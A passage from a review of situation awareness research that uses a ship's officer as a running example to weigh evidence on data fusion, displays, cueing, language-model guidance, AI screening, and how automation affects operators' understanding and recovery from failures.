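Forecasts at this level are also hard to score. If the software predicts a collision and the officer turns and avoids it, an evaluator who compares forecasts with events will count a good warning as a false alarm. A fair evaluation compares the forecast with what would have happened if she had held her course. The evaluator can rerun a simulated encounter to find this out, but not a real one at sea.

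These levels resemble Endsley's three, with objects corresponding to perception, relations to comprehension, and impact to projection. The resemblance is not a coincidence, since Llinas and colleagues attribute much of the JDL model's value to people recognising its functions as things they did in their own minds.

The JDL levels match Endsley's only loosely. Tracking already requires prediction, which Endsley puts at her highest level. The officer's knowledge that she must keep clear of the tanker counts as comprehension for Endsley because it bears on her goals, but goals enter the JDL model only at Level 3. The larger difference is that the JDL levels classify what a person or machine estimates, while Endsley's describe what a person knows.

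### Rules, classifiers and language models

Software can use very different methods to turn tracks into a statement such as "the trawler is fishing", and its typical errors depend on the method.

In a rule-based system, people write the concepts and rules in advance. They often start with an ontology, a formal list of the kinds of things in a field and the relations those things can have. Particular facts arranged according to the ontology form a knowledge graph. AISA, a European research project that finished in 2022, built such a system for air traffic control. Tukarić, Samardžić and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Artificial Situational Awareness Assessment of a Novel ATC Support System*. Its knowledge graph holds each aircraft's actual altitude and the altitude the controller has cleared it to fly at. The system uses rules to compare the two and produce statements, for example that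 an aircraft is descending towards its cleared level. Anyone can trace a statement back to the rule and facts that produced it.

The facts may be stale, however. Steinberg's formal notation shows what a system needs to store in order to avoid this. He writes a unit of information as

(*r*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, *h*, *k*, *p*)

where *r* is a relation, the *x*'s are the things it relates, *h* is the place, *k* is the time and *p* is the probability that the statement is true. A full record might be that the trawler was fishing at a certain position at 21:40, with a probability of 0.9. If the software keeps only "the trawler is fishing", it will go on treating this as certain and current at midnight.

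Another kind of error occurs when the software's list of possibilities omits the true one. Suppose the software assumes that a floating object is either a buoy or a boat, with equal odds, but the object is a shipping container that has fallen overboard. The radar data would have a probability of 1 in 10,000 if the object were a buoy and 1 in 1,000,000 if it were a boat. Both explanations fit the data very poorly, but Bayes' rule divides all the probability between them, so the software reports a buoy with 99 per cent confidence. Designers can add an "unknown" category, but they then have to decide how likely unknown objects are and what data they would produce.

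Trained classifiers replace written rules with patterns learned from labelled examples. They can use cues that people cannot put into words, such as the texture of a radar image. Like rule-based systems, they usually choose from a fixed list of categories, and they are least reliable in conditions that were rare in training. A classifier trained on pictures of trawlers in daylight may fail in fog, and may still give the wrong answer a high score.

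To check for this problem, AISA compares the data going into its conflict predictor with the average values in the predictor's training data and reports how far they differ. This can catch an aircraft flying at an unusual speed but is less likely to catch an unusual combination of ordinary values. The project also planned to use its rules to check its classifiers. According to the University of Linz's *AISA* page, the researchers set out to explore how far logical reasoning could expose false estimates from machine learning.

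Language models produce the most readable descriptions and are not limited to a fixed list of possibilities. Given the tracks, the radio log and an image of the radar screen, a model can write the officer a paragraph describing the situation around her. It generates the text from this material and from patterns in its training data, which does not guarantee that a record supports each statement. If the log shows only that the trawler turned, the model might write that the trawler has hauled in its nets and is heading home. Trawlers often do that, so the sentence is plausible, and it reads just like the supported sentences.

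A model that misreads a radar image may then reason correctly about vessels that aren't there. A model may also give different answers to the same question, which is a particular problem in monitoring, where an operator may repeat a question every few minutes. If the answer changes, she will assume the situation has changed.

Combining these methods can also combine their errors. A fusion system might count the helicopter crew's report twice and pass its 45 per cent estimate to a language model, which then writes that two sources indicate a hostile vessel. Because that sentence omits the estimate, its reader cannot notice that the estimate was wrong.

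### Whether the machine itself is aware

Some engineers say their goal is to give the machine situation awareness of its own, beyond a correct description. The AISA project, an explicit attempt at this, adopted Endsley's definition, and its goal was for controllers and software to share awareness of the traffic. Tukarić and colleagues, who worked on the project, then assessed how aware their system was.

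Jantsch and Tammemäe published a framework in 2014 with six levels of awareness, numbered from 0 to 5. A system moves up by meeting more conditions. At the lower levels, it must derive meaningful values from measurements, interpret them robustly, judge whether they are desirable and react appropriately. Level 3 also requires a history of how those values and the system's own performance have changed. Level 4 requires the system to simulate the effects of possible actions, and Level 5 requires it to distinguish between itself, its environment and its peers.

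Tukarić and colleagues concluded that AISA was "conditionally" at Level 5, the highest. The condition was that its checks on incoming data, which caught only some errors, be improved. But the system did not run in real time, its parts were not fully integrated, and the assessment rated the whole system at each level by its best-performing part.

Some of the individual judgements were also generous. Level 1 requires a system to reduce the difference between actual and desired values. AISA was judged to meet this requirement because it showed such differences to the controller, who would then act on them, even though the assessment had placed the controller outside the system. It met the requirement about peers because its knowledge graph contained altitudes agreed with neighbouring air traffic services. Tukarić and colleagues are open about all of these choices and found the exercise useful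 for locating weak parts of the system, but it is very weak evidence that the machine was aware of anything.

The project also compared the system's outputs with controllers' own awareness. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, it analysed which of the controllers' monitoring tasks software could take over, and a successor project, AWARE, aims to add the controller's intentions and goals. This addresses a gap, since what is relevant to a controller depends on the controller's goals.

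Endsley has herself applied the term to software. In *A framework for representing agent and human situation awareness*, Jones, Connors and Endsley (2011) consider how a software agent could generate and maintain the two upper levels, comprehension and projection, and how it should represent them internally. They also consider how the agent's awareness and the operator's might affect each other, including when the two conflict. The framework is theoretical, but its attention to conflict is valuable. If the officer believes that the trawler can manoeuvre and the software classifies it as fishing, one of them is wrong, and a well-designed system would reveal the disagreement.

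A tester could freeze the officer's simulator and ask the software the six SAGAT questions instead of her. The software would probably give the tanker's distance more accurately than she did, and it would describe the trawler wrongly if the crew had set their transmitter incorrectly. A buyer could use the scores to judge how good the software's description is. Calling the software aware would add nothing to the scores, and could lead people to conclude mistakenly that the person using it must be aware as well.

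### Awareness spread over people and equipment

*Is situation awareness all in the mind* describes three traditions. Psychologists place awareness in people's minds, and engineers place it in the displays and objects that people use. Specialists in systems ergonomics place it in the interaction between the two, and hold that it is a mistake to look for it in either the person or the machine.

*Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems* (Stanton, Stewart and colleagues, 2006) proposes a theory of distributed situation awareness and opens with the example of a fire crew. A handheld analyser measures a toxic gas, compares the level with a threshold and indicates a hazard. The firefighter carrying it reads the display, realises that he is in danger and decides to leave. The incident commander, who has not seen the reading, sees him pause in the doorway, concludes that the crew is at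 risk and makes the sound decision to order them back to the vehicles.

Stanton and colleagues infer that the knowledge behind the decision was spread across the whole system. They define distributed situation awareness as "activated knowledge for a specific task within a system", and they count equipment among its holders. Each person or device has its own view of the scene, suited to its purpose, and these views must be compatible but need not be the same. One part of the system can also make up for a gap in another, as when the analyser alerts a firefighter who did not know there was gas.

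The theory explains teamwork well. In a warship's operations room, nobody knows everything, and trying to make everyone know the same things would waste their attention. Stanton and colleagues studied such rooms in simulators for the Royal Navy's Type 23 frigates. They observed the crews' communications, interviewed an expert about the decisions in each scenario, and used the interviews to draw networks of the knowledge the system needed at each stage. A designer could use such a network to see what would happen if one link failed. The network does not show whether the right person knew the right thing at a particular moment, which SAGAT measures.

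In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, Endsley (2015) compares her model with distributed awareness and other newer theories. She argues that criticisms of it rest on misreadings and that it does not need replacing. The basic objection to calling software aware comes from her definition, under which awareness is something a person has, and a device that contains information is not aware of it. A gas analyser, for example, only compares a reading with a threshold. Whoever chose the threshold knew that prolonged exposure above it harms people.

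Stanton and colleagues nearly concede this. They attribute awareness to equipment "at least in the sense that they are holders of contextually-relevant information", which few people would deny. They also allow that, in Endsley's terms, the analyser might only perceive, while the firefighter comprehends and the commander projects. Much of the dispute is therefore about terminology.

The disagreement over whether a receiver can hold awareness is more than verbal when somebody wants to test a product. Suppose the receiver on the officer's bridge has stored the trawler's message that it is fishing, on a page that nobody has opened. Stanton and colleagues would look for the broken link between the receiver and the officer, and Endsley would say that the officer doesn't know. They would probably recommend the same repair. But if information in the receiver already counts as awareness, then any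 working receiver produces awareness, and no test could show otherwise. Stanton and colleagues could fairly reply that an unread message is not "activated" knowledge, but a tester would have to find out whether anyone on the bridge had used the message to know whether it was activated.

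## What people take from displays of processed data

A ship's computer may hold an accurate description of the situation, but the officer learns of it only through what she sees and hears on the bridge. Many decision support systems just gather, filter, highlight or combine data and leave the choice of action to the user.

If forty vessels are in radar range and the software shows a ship's officer only the three that will pass within a mile, she has far less searching to do. A display can also show relations that she would otherwise have to work out. For example, a tanker's steady bearing and shrinking distance are separate readings, but a line drawn to the point where the tanker and her ship will meet combines them. She can then give more attention to things the software has no data about, such as a trawler's lights.

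The same features can hurt her understanding. A filter that removes thirty-seven harmless vessels will also remove a small boat that becomes dangerous when it turns. A red mark on the tanker draws her attention away from the trawler. The line to the meeting point looks the same whether the tanker's last reported position is one second or four minutes old, although a ship at 12 knots covers 0.8 nautical miles in four minutes.

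### Showing how readings relate

Traditional control rooms in nuclear power plants give each sensor its own indicator. Suppose 100 kilograms of water a second flow into a tank and 97 flow out. Both readings may be within their normal ranges, so no alarm sounds, and the operator will find the leak only by comparing them. In ecological interface design, designers start from the purposes of the plant and the physical laws it obeys, then draw graphics that show whether the expected relations hold. A line joining the two flows, for example, would tilt as soon as they differed. Conventional designers list the information that operators need for anticipated events. A mass balance fails whatever the cause of the leak, so a graphic of it should also help operators with unanticipated events.

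Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008), in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, compared three kinds of display using six licensed crews in a full simulator of their own type of plant. The three were ecological displays, a computerised version of the plant's original wall panels, and an improved version of those panels with some graphics and small trend charts. Each crew worked through six incidents, two with each kind of display. Written procedures covered only three of the incidents. An expert scored the turbine operator's actions against solutions that specialists had prepared in advance.

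The ecological displays had a marked advantage in the five to ten minutes before the first alarm, during the incidents that no procedure covered. The differences were negligible everywhere else. Lau and colleagues had also expected an advantage after the alarm, when the operators had to solve the problem, but did not find one.

The result depends on six operators, each of whom used each display once for each type of incident. The researchers also adjusted the scores for how difficult the operators said the work was. The newer displays seem to have made the work feel easier, so this adjustment may have removed part of their effect, and the adjusted scores are harder to interpret than raw ones. On the other hand, the operators were used to traditional displays and had about seven hours of training on the new ones, which probably put the ecological displays at a disadvantage.

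The team measured both performance and awareness in this experiment. Kwok (2007), in *Ecological Interface Design for Turbine Secondary Systems in a Nuclear Power Plant*, used three measures of awareness, one based on self-ratings and two on questions about the plant. Operators using the ecological displays had levels of awareness comparable to those of operators using traditional ones, though Kwok predicted that they would do better with more training. Burns and colleagues, who also analysed awareness in the experiment, were more positive. They found an advantage for the ecological displays only when operators had no procedure to follow, and concluded that such displays could improve awareness in unanticipated situations. This advantage is narrow, and few other studies have tested professionals on both awareness and performance. But it occurs where a display can help most, before any alarm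 has alerted the operators.

*Evaluation of an Ecological Interface Design for Military Command and Control* reports broader gains. Experienced army officers directed simulated tactical operations with either an ecological display or a version of their existing one. The ecological display was significantly better on six of seven measures, including the officers' reports on the condition and activities of friendly and enemy forces. Such reports show whether officers can get the facts from a display, which is close to a test of perception. They are weaker evidence of whether officers can predict what the enemy will do next.

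Evidence from anaesthesia has a similar limit. Tscholl and colleagues replaced the numbers and curves on a patient monitor with an animated figure of the patient, whose colour, breathing and pulse change with the readings. After looking for only a few seconds, anaesthetists recalled more vital signs from the figure than from an ordinary monitor. This measured perception directly rather than inferring it from patient outcomes, but recalling that oxygen is low and the pulse is fast is not the same as knowing why. The figure also shows that a reading is low without showing how low, so the anaesthetist still needs the number.

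### Keeping track of many contacts

Officers in a warship's operations room may have to follow dozens of aircraft and ships at once. The US Navy studied how they do this in its Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme, begun after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the mistakes that experienced officers made with their existing displays. They confused track 7003 with track 7033, remembered a descending aircraft as climbing, and attached past events to the wrong aircraft. They also held on to their first assessment of a contact after new information arrived.

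Most of these failures involve memory, and the Navy's prototype display was designed to reduce the load on it. The designers chose to rearrange data the ship's systems already held rather than filter it or process it heavily. One panel plotted the selected aircraft's altitude and distance over time, so that an officer could see what it had been doing. Another listed the evidence for and against the current assessment of the aircraft, along with the assumptions behind it. To treat an aircraft as a threat, for example, an officer might have to assume that it was carrying a weapon, and seeing this written down might prompt him to send a friendly aircraft to look. A third panel showed which preplanned actions were due and which the crew had already taken, so the prototype came close to recommending actions.

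Eight expert teams, each led by a commanding officer and a tactical action officer, ran two scenarios with the prototype and two without it. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions near a coast, with many ambiguous contacts and little time. Observers who checked once a minute found the two officers attending to the prototype 66 per cent of the time. The officers rated its usefulness at 5.97 out of 7 and asked to be able to overrule its priorities and threat assessments.

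Morrison and colleagues concluded that the prototype improved awareness, but only part of their evidence comes from asking the officers what they knew. At set times, testers asked each team which contacts mattered most and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. Teams with the prototype named significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through the scenarios. There was no difference late in the scenarios, perhaps because the critical contacts were obvious by then. These questions are a reasonable test of whether officers know what is relevant, but the prototype included a list of contacts ranked by priority, and the officers could consult it when they answered. Some may have read the answer from the list without understanding why a contact was near the top.

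The other evidence is indirect because it concerns teams' decisions. Teams with the prototype were more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. Morrison and colleagues had also predicted that well-informed teams would delay provocative actions, such as warning an aircraft or pointing a fire-control radar at it, but the number of contacts subjected to these actions did not change.

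The evidence from the teams' conversations is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract reports significantly fewer communications to clarify the situation, but in the detailed results the overall amount of clarifying talk did not differ. Teams did exchange less sensor data by voice, and a smaller share of their clarifying talk was about speed, altitude and electronic signals, which the prototype displayed. Even a drop in talk would be ambiguous, because officers who ask fewer questions may already know the answers or may have stopped checking with each other.

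### One picture for everyone

The largest improvement in results comes from air combat. In the mid-1990s, the US Air Force flew more than 12,000 sorties in mock battles that ranged from two fighters against two to eight against sixteen. One side flew F-15s with either voice radio alone or voice radio and Link 16, a data link that shows each pilot the aircraft that others have detected. A radar aircraft supported the F-15s in every battle, and their opponents' capabilities stayed the same. By day, the F-15s shot down 3.10 opponents for each aircraft they lost with voice alone and 8.11 with Link 16. By night, the figures were 3.62 and 9.40. The data link multiplied the ratio by about 2.6 in both cases.

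In 2005, RAND, an American research organisation, tried to explain the improvement. A controller on the radio can read out about three aircraft positions every ten seconds, and each pilot has to turn the words into a mental map. A fighter at 500 knots travels about two and a half kilometres in those ten seconds, so the map is always going out of date. Link 16 can carry up to 128 position reports a second and displays the map on a screen.

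RAND modeled one battle between four fighters on each side. It scored each pilot's information about the position of every aircraft as 1 if the report was less than a second old, 0.25 if one to ten seconds old, and 0 if older. It scored speed and direction in the same way, and gave credit for knowing that an aircraft was there and which side it was on. The average score was 0.40 with voice alone and 0.91 with Link 16.

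RAND's model estimated the pilots' awareness, which nobody measured, from the information that reached them, so the link between better information and better awareness was an assumption. The evidence about their actual awareness comes from formal interviews with two pilots, one of whom had been a key participant in the trials, and from discussions with four others. They said that Link 16 reduced the work of building a picture of the situation and left them more time for tactics. A wingman no longer had to guard against attackers from unknown directions and could also attack. One fighter could chase an opponent towards other fighters waiting with their radars off.

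RAND acknowledged that it had no data on how pilots gained awareness during the battles, but thought the interviews supported its explanation. The explanation is plausible, because such an ambush is hard to carry out unless the pilots know where everyone is. The trials are strong evidence that the data link improved results and reasonable but indirect evidence that it improved awareness. They are weaker evidence for software that interprets data, because Link 16 did little interpreting. It automatically merged reports about friendly aircraft but left the pilots to work out when two reports were about the same enemy.

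Armed forces call a display that shows everyone the same tracks a common operational picture. Its users share the same data, but they may not understand it the same way, and they also share any errors in it. If one pilot mishears a radio message, another may have heard it correctly and can correct him. But if a data link labels an airliner as an enemy aircraft, every pilot sees the same wrong label. Their agreement may then reassure them, although it is no more evidence than a single screen would be.

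A tidy display can also hide how uncertain its data are. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* argues that military decision support systems lack an effective way to display uncertainty, and that this limits the awareness they provide. It proposes a simulation to test whether showing uncertainty improves awareness and decisions when artificial intelligence helps to recognise targets. On the officer's bridge, the software could mark the tanker with a circle that grows as the last report ages. She would see which positions to trust, but forty circles would bring back the clutter the software was supposed to remove.

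### What highlighting hides

Unlike filtering, target cueing leaves everything on the display and marks the items that the software classifies as important. In experiments that Yeh, Wickens and colleagues ran from the late 1990s, people searched a landscape for military targets. Cues helped them find the targets they expected, but also drew their attention away from more important targets that were unexpected and unmarked. A person who has found the marked tank may stop searching before noticing a more dangerous object beside it.

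Some invented figures show how such a cost can disappear in an average. Suppose the officer notices 80 per cent of dangerous vessels without cues. With cues, she notices 95 per cent of those the software marks and 50 per cent of those it doesn't. If the software marks nine dangerous vessels in ten, the share she notices is:

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5%

The cues help her overall, and would as long as the software marked more than two thirds of the dangerous vessels. But she has become much worse at noticing the vessels it doesn't mark. If the software tends to miss small wooden boats, her ship is now more dangerous to them than it was before. A trial would not reveal this if it reported only the total number of dangerous vessels she noticed.

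The form of a cue also matters. Pei, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Factors Affecting the Situational Awareness of Armored Vehicle Occupants*, had 30 people operate an armoured vehicle simulator and scored their awareness with SAGAT and self-ratings. Scores were lower when an abnormal instrument reading appeared in larger type than when it turned red. The eye-tracking data suggested that the larger type drew attention from the fighting to the instruments. Combined visual and sound warnings produced higher scores than either alone, but the people who had only sound also had no map, so they had less information as well as fewer cues. The study is suggestive at best, because its statistics are unreliable. It describes skilled participants as significantly better than beginners, then reports that the difference was not statistically significant.

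Highlighting fewer items can help people find the important ones. Frame and colleagues (2022) compared an aid that highlighted every person and vehicle in a military scene with one that highlighted only the most relevant items, including easily missed ones such as gas canisters. People identified the essential items better with the selective aid. Selective highlighting works only if the software can identify what is relevant to the operator.

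Software can also give a cue only when the operator seems to need one. In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) tested such a system with 25 students, most of them in military training. Each student commanded three simulated drone operators who were protecting a convoy in hostile territory. An eye tracker followed the student's gaze on the main map. If the student did not look at an important change, such as the loss of a drone, within three seconds, the software showed a message, changed a colour or made a box blink. Students who looked in time got no cue, which kept the screen uncluttered.

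Every student did one trial with the cues and one without. Scores combined the convoy's remaining health, the time taken and the number of late air strikes reported. They were significantly higher with the cues, but only among students who had done the trial without cues first. Students who started with the cues scored about the same in both trials.

Practice alone would not produce this pattern, although it looks like a practice effect. Suppose a beginner scores 60, and practice and the cues each add 5 points. Students who start without cues would score 60 and then 70, while students who start with cues would score 65 both times, because practice makes up for losing the cues. If the cues added nothing, the second group would score 60 with them and 65 without them, and the cues would appear harmful. In the experiment, the students who started with cues scored slightly higher with them than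 without them, though not significantly. The result therefore fits a real benefit from the cues about as large as the benefit from practice, provided that both groups gained equally from practice. Jei and colleagues suggest instead that the cues may help mainly people who already know the task, and they recommend testing separate groups with and without cues.

Nobody measured the students' awareness, so it is unknown whether the cues improved it. One student said that the messages made him feel "a little more secure and aware", but 88 per cent of the students said they had not noticed the cues. After an interruption, students made their first decision no faster with the cues than without them. With the cues, they spent less time looking at the convoy's health bar. They may have taken in information more efficiently, or the convoy may have been under attack less often, so that its health needed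 less watching.

Like other eye tracking, the method measures where commanders look but not whether they notice a change. A commander who looks at where a drone has disappeared but doesn't notice that it is gone therefore gets no cue.

### Guidance in words

A language model can turn processed data into sentences, but reading them competes with watching the scene for the operator's visual attention. *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue* (Oveisi and Manjunatha, 2026) reports a study of this in which 13 people searched a simulated building for victims. They moved through rooms and corridors on a grid, found keys for locked doors, avoided fire and tried to reach the victims before they died. Each person did two trials with a language model and one without, each lasting up to 15 minutes. The model described the scene and, on request, advised where to go next.

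With the model, people rescued more victims per step and earned higher scores, but they did not rescue significantly more victims in total. They spent less time looking at the building and more at the chat window, and their gaze rested on each thing more briefly.

The gain in scores may have come simply from seeing the victims' health. Each request for guidance also revealed this information for five seconds, and people working without the model could never see it. People lost 20 points for picking up a dead victim and earned 10 for rescuing a healthy one, so knowing who was alive helped a good deal. A plain display of the same health readings might have raised scores as much, but the experiment had no such condition. It therefore measured the combined effect of the readings and the advice, and can't show how much people gained from having a language model explain the situation.

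Oveisi and Manjunatha also found that the people they classified as experts kept more of their attention on the building than novices did. They interpret this to mean that experts checked the guidance against the scene while novices relied on it passively. But a computer sorted participants into the two groups by their results on two short tests, one of tracking moving objects and one of finding a shape among similar shapes, and neither group consisted of rescuers. The finding may therefore mean only that people who are good at dividing their visual attention keep doing so when a chat window appears.

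The experiment did not measure awareness either. Looking at the building less could have reduced people's awareness of it, or the chat could have given them the information they would have looked for. Freezing the task to question people could help distinguish these possibilities, especially if the questions covered things missing from the model's messages, such as a fire behind the next door.

### Better outcomes from an unmeasured mind

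Medicine offers the clearest case in which a system improved outcomes but its users' understanding was not examined. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published results from a Swedish breast cancer screening trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two procedures. In one, two radiologists read each woman's X-rays as usual. In the other, software marked suspicious areas and scored the images for risk, and the score determined whether one radiologist or two would read them. Screening with the software detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it.

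Random assignment and the size of the trial make this better evidence of benefit than any of the experiments with displays. Among 1,000 screened women who have cancer, the difference means that screening finds the cancer in 67 more. However, the trial measured the effect of the whole procedure, and several things could have produced it. The marks may have led radiologists to examine the right areas and understand what they saw. Radiologists may have trusted the marks and called women back without seeing much themselves. Or the software may have helped mainly by sending the riskiest images to two readers, which could improve detection even if no radiologist understood any image better.

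Among women with cancer, which explanation is right matters only to those whose cancer the software misses. If the software has made radiologists better at reading images, they have a good chance of finding these cancers anyway. If they have instead learned to look where the marks are, their chance is lower than it was without the software. To find out which has happened, researchers would have to record what radiologists notice in images that contain a cancer but no mark.

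## Why recommendations and automatic decisions can weaken understanding

When a screen marks a tanker, the ship's officer must still decide what to do about it. Many systems also recommend a turn, and some make the turn themselves, so she no longer has to put the facts together before acting.

Suppose the system on a ship's bridge has recommended good courses for six months. One night, the crew of a trawler have not set their transmitter to show that they are fishing, and the system recommends a turn that would take the ship across their nets. The officer on watch has a few minutes to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is and steer the ship herself. Researchers use the term "out-of-the-loop problem" for the difficulty people have doing this after a period of watching automation do the work.

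### The proposed causes

In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, Endsley attributes the problem to fading skill and loss of situation awareness. She gives several possible reasons for the loss of awareness, and these need different remedies.

One cause is a lapse of vigilance. People are bad at watching for rare events, and their minds wander. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes a simulator experiment by Casner and Schooler, who asked pilots at set moments during an approach what they were thinking about. The pilots thought more about unrelated matters when the automation was doing more and they had no need to interact with it. They tended not to use the time to plan the rest of the flight.

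Complacency, or trusting the automation too much to keep checking it, is harder to identify. In the first experiment to find evidence of it, Parasuraman and others had people without pilot training track a target, manage fuel and watch for engine faults in a flight simulation. They caught over 70 per cent of the faults when they did everything by hand, but far fewer when automation watched for faults and they had to catch the ones it missed. The drop disappeared when watching the automation was their only task, so people in this experiment monitored it badly only when other work competed for their attention.

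Checking a reliable system less often can also be sensible. Gouraud and colleagues mention systems that fail once in ten million hours. An officer who works 80,000 hours in her career has less than a 1 per cent chance of seeing such a failure, and checking for it takes time away from watching the sea. Whether she is complacent depends on how often the system fails, which she may have no way of knowing.

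A third explanation is that people understand less when they receive an answer than when they work it out, even if they are paying attention. Memory research offers some support. In 1978 Slamecka and Graf showed some people pairs of related words, such as "rapid" and "fast", and gave others only the first word and the first letter of the second. People who produced the second word themselves remembered it better. A 2007 review of 86 studies of this generation effect by Bertsch and others found an average advantage of 0.4 standard deviations, which means the average person who produced the words would remember more than about two thirds of those who read them.

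Experiments on the generation effect often test memory for word lists, but an officer on a ship's bridge needs to understand a scene that keeps changing. Remembering where a tanker was ten minutes ago is of limited use to her. The effect makes it plausible that she would know more about a turn she had worked out herself than about one a system recommended, but it doesn't show how much more.

Testing this on professionals is difficult. In *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload*, Endsley and Rodgers (1997) had 20 air traffic controllers watch re-creations of real incidents in which aircraft had come too close together, to roughly approximate a controller's job under heavy automation. According to Gouraud and colleagues, the controllers were poor at detecting these conflicts. But the study had no comparison group actively controlling the same traffic, and Endsley and Rodgers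 acknowledged that they could not tell how a passive observer's awareness differs from an active participant's.

Automation can also remove or change the feedback that would have helped an operator notice a problem. In 1995, the crew of a Boeing 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, wanted to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo, marked R on their chart. They entered R in the flight computer, whose database used that letter for a beacon near Bogotá. The aircraft turned left, away from Cali. In Endsley's account, the crew took more than a minute to notice and several more to work out what had happened. They then turned back towards their course while still descending, and hit a mountain.

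The crew's map display clearly showed the route they had programmed, but not the terrain. A wrongly programmed route therefore looked like any other, and nothing on the map showed that the descent was dangerous. More vigilance might have helped the crew notice the turn sooner, but it could not have made the display show terrain.

Data fusion can also remove feedback. Endsley and Kiris (1993), in *Information Presentation for Expert Systems in Future Fighter Aircraft*, point out that pilots used to know which sensor each piece of data came from and what that sensor's weaknesses were. A program that merges the data and recommends an action hides this information, so the pilot has less information for judging how far to trust the recommendation.

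Skills fade over months or years, so a single afternoon in a simulator can't reveal the loss. An officer may understand that she has to pass behind the tanker and still handle the ship clumsily because she hasn't done it by hand since spring. In 2025 Budzyń and others reported on experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced software to spot polyps during colonoscopies. In examinations without the software, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The decline is consistent with fading skill, but the patients or the workload may also have changed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

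### A program that chose the route

Endsley and Kiris tried to separate these causes in an experiment that they published in 1995. People solved route-finding problems for a car with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules in place of a human expert. There were five levels of control:

- The person decided alone.
- The program suggested a route and the person decided.
- The program decided, but acted only if the person agreed.
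- The program decided and acted unless the person objected.
- The program decided and acted alone.

The program then failed, and everyone had to choose without it.

A problem from their 1993 study shows what such a program can take away. A driver who is running late can afford only four gallons of fuel:

| Route | Fuel | Time | Program's probability that it is best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Freeway | 4.2 gallons | 2 h 10 min | 25% |
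| Two-lane highway | 3.2 gallons | 2 h 30 min | 63% |
| Main road | 3.0 gallons | 3 h 5 min | 12% |

The highway is the best route because the freeway needs too much fuel and the highway is the faster of the other two. Anyone who works this out also learns that the freeway needs only 0.2 gallons more than is available. If the police close the highway, that person will immediately think of finding a little more fuel. Someone who simply accepts the 63 per cent makes the same choice but has to start from the beginning when the highway closes.

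In the 1995 experiment, automation lowered people's comprehension but not their perception. They still knew the facts in the problems, but they understood less about what those facts meant for their goals. After the program failed, people who had worked under full automation took longer to decide than people who had been deciding for themselves. Intermediate levels of automation caused smaller losses of awareness and shorter delays.

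Endsley and Kiris concluded, by eliminating other explanations, that the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause. Lost feedback could not explain the result because the program had not removed any information from the screen. People had also kept up with the facts, so their vigilance had not lapsed, and the short experiment left little time for skills to fade.

The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't fully exclude complacency. A person who trusts the program may read all the figures and not bother to work out what they imply. That would lower comprehension without affecting perception, just as passive processing would. The two explanations lead to different remedies. Showing people some of the program's mistakes should help if trust is the problem, but if people can't fully understand a choice without making it, they need to make some of the choices themselves.

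### Higher awareness when the computer chose

Four years later, Endsley and Kaber reported something close to the opposite in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Thirty people had to clear targets moving across a screen, earning points for those they cleared in time and penalties for those they missed. The task involved monitoring the screen, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. Endsley and Kaber divided these four steps between person and computer in ten ways, from fully manual to fully automatic.

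When the computer selected the option, people had higher awareness and lower workload, but performance improved only slightly. Performance improved most when the computer carried out the actions, as long as the system worked. After a failure, people recovered better if they had been carrying out some of the actions themselves. Willems and Heiney (2002), in *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment*, report that recovery was worse at levels of automation that let people queue up targets well in advance. Those people had been thinking about later actions when the failure required them to act immediately.

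People and the computer performed worse when they generated options together than when either did it alone. This is probably because someone given a list of suggestions has to read it, compare it with her own ideas and decide which to trust. Endsley and Kiris cite a similar finding by Selcon, who showed people the probabilities that a program assigned to its options. People decided faster when one option was clearly ahead. But when the probabilities were close, which is when people most needed help, they took longer than people who saw no probabilities.

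The tasks probably explain much of the difference between the 1995 and 1999 results. A route-finding problem doesn't change while a person works on it, and she comes to understand the routes by comparing them. If the program compares them for her, she loses that understanding and gains little, because she had enough time to do it herself. When the task involves targets that keep moving, someone busy choosing between two of them can't watch the other eight, so a computer that chooses for her may let her see more of the screen. An officer with only a tanker and a trawler to think about is closer to the route-finding case, while an officer in a crowded strait is closer to the moving-target case.

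If this is right, automation should improve awareness more, or at least harm it less, when people are busy. Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Maritime Situation Awareness Depend on Navigation Automation and Mental Workload?*, tested this on a simulated coastal ship in the Baltic Sea, using SAGAT to measure awareness. Helmsmen were less aware when the autopilot was navigating than when they steered by hand, and less aware under high workload than under low. The autopilot lowered awareness about as much when they were busy as when they were not. This is evidence against the workload explanation, but it is not decisive, because an autopilot takes over the steering and leaves most of the thinking to the helmsman.

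In Endsley's list of the ten levels tested in the 1999 experiment, the computer carried out every option that it alone selected. The arrangements that raised awareness therefore also kept people from acting themselves, which made them worse at recovering from a failure. Knowing where the targets were evidently did not make people ready to take over, which matters to anyone who relies on awareness scores. With 30 people and ten levels, no single comparison is very secure, but Kaber and Endsley again found better awareness with computer help in decision-making in 2004, so the result was probably not due to chance.

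### Recommendations in a simulated submarine

Neither experiment isolates the effect of adding recommendations to a system that already analyses data. Tatasciore, Loft and colleagues came closer in *The Benefits and Costs of Low and High Degree of Automation* (2020). Students acted as submarine operators, tracking the positions and behaviour of surrounding vessels. Some worked without automation, some had software that gathered and analysed information, and some had software that recommended decisions. Late in the task, the software either shut down or began giving wrong advice.

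Software that only analysed information improved performance moderately, but it lowered awareness and made students worse at tasks it did not support. Software that recommended decisions improved performance more and also reduced workload. It harmed performance on unsupported tasks about as much as the analysis software did, and it did not lower awareness any further. Students coped when they knew either kind of software had shut down, and also when the recommendations were wrong.

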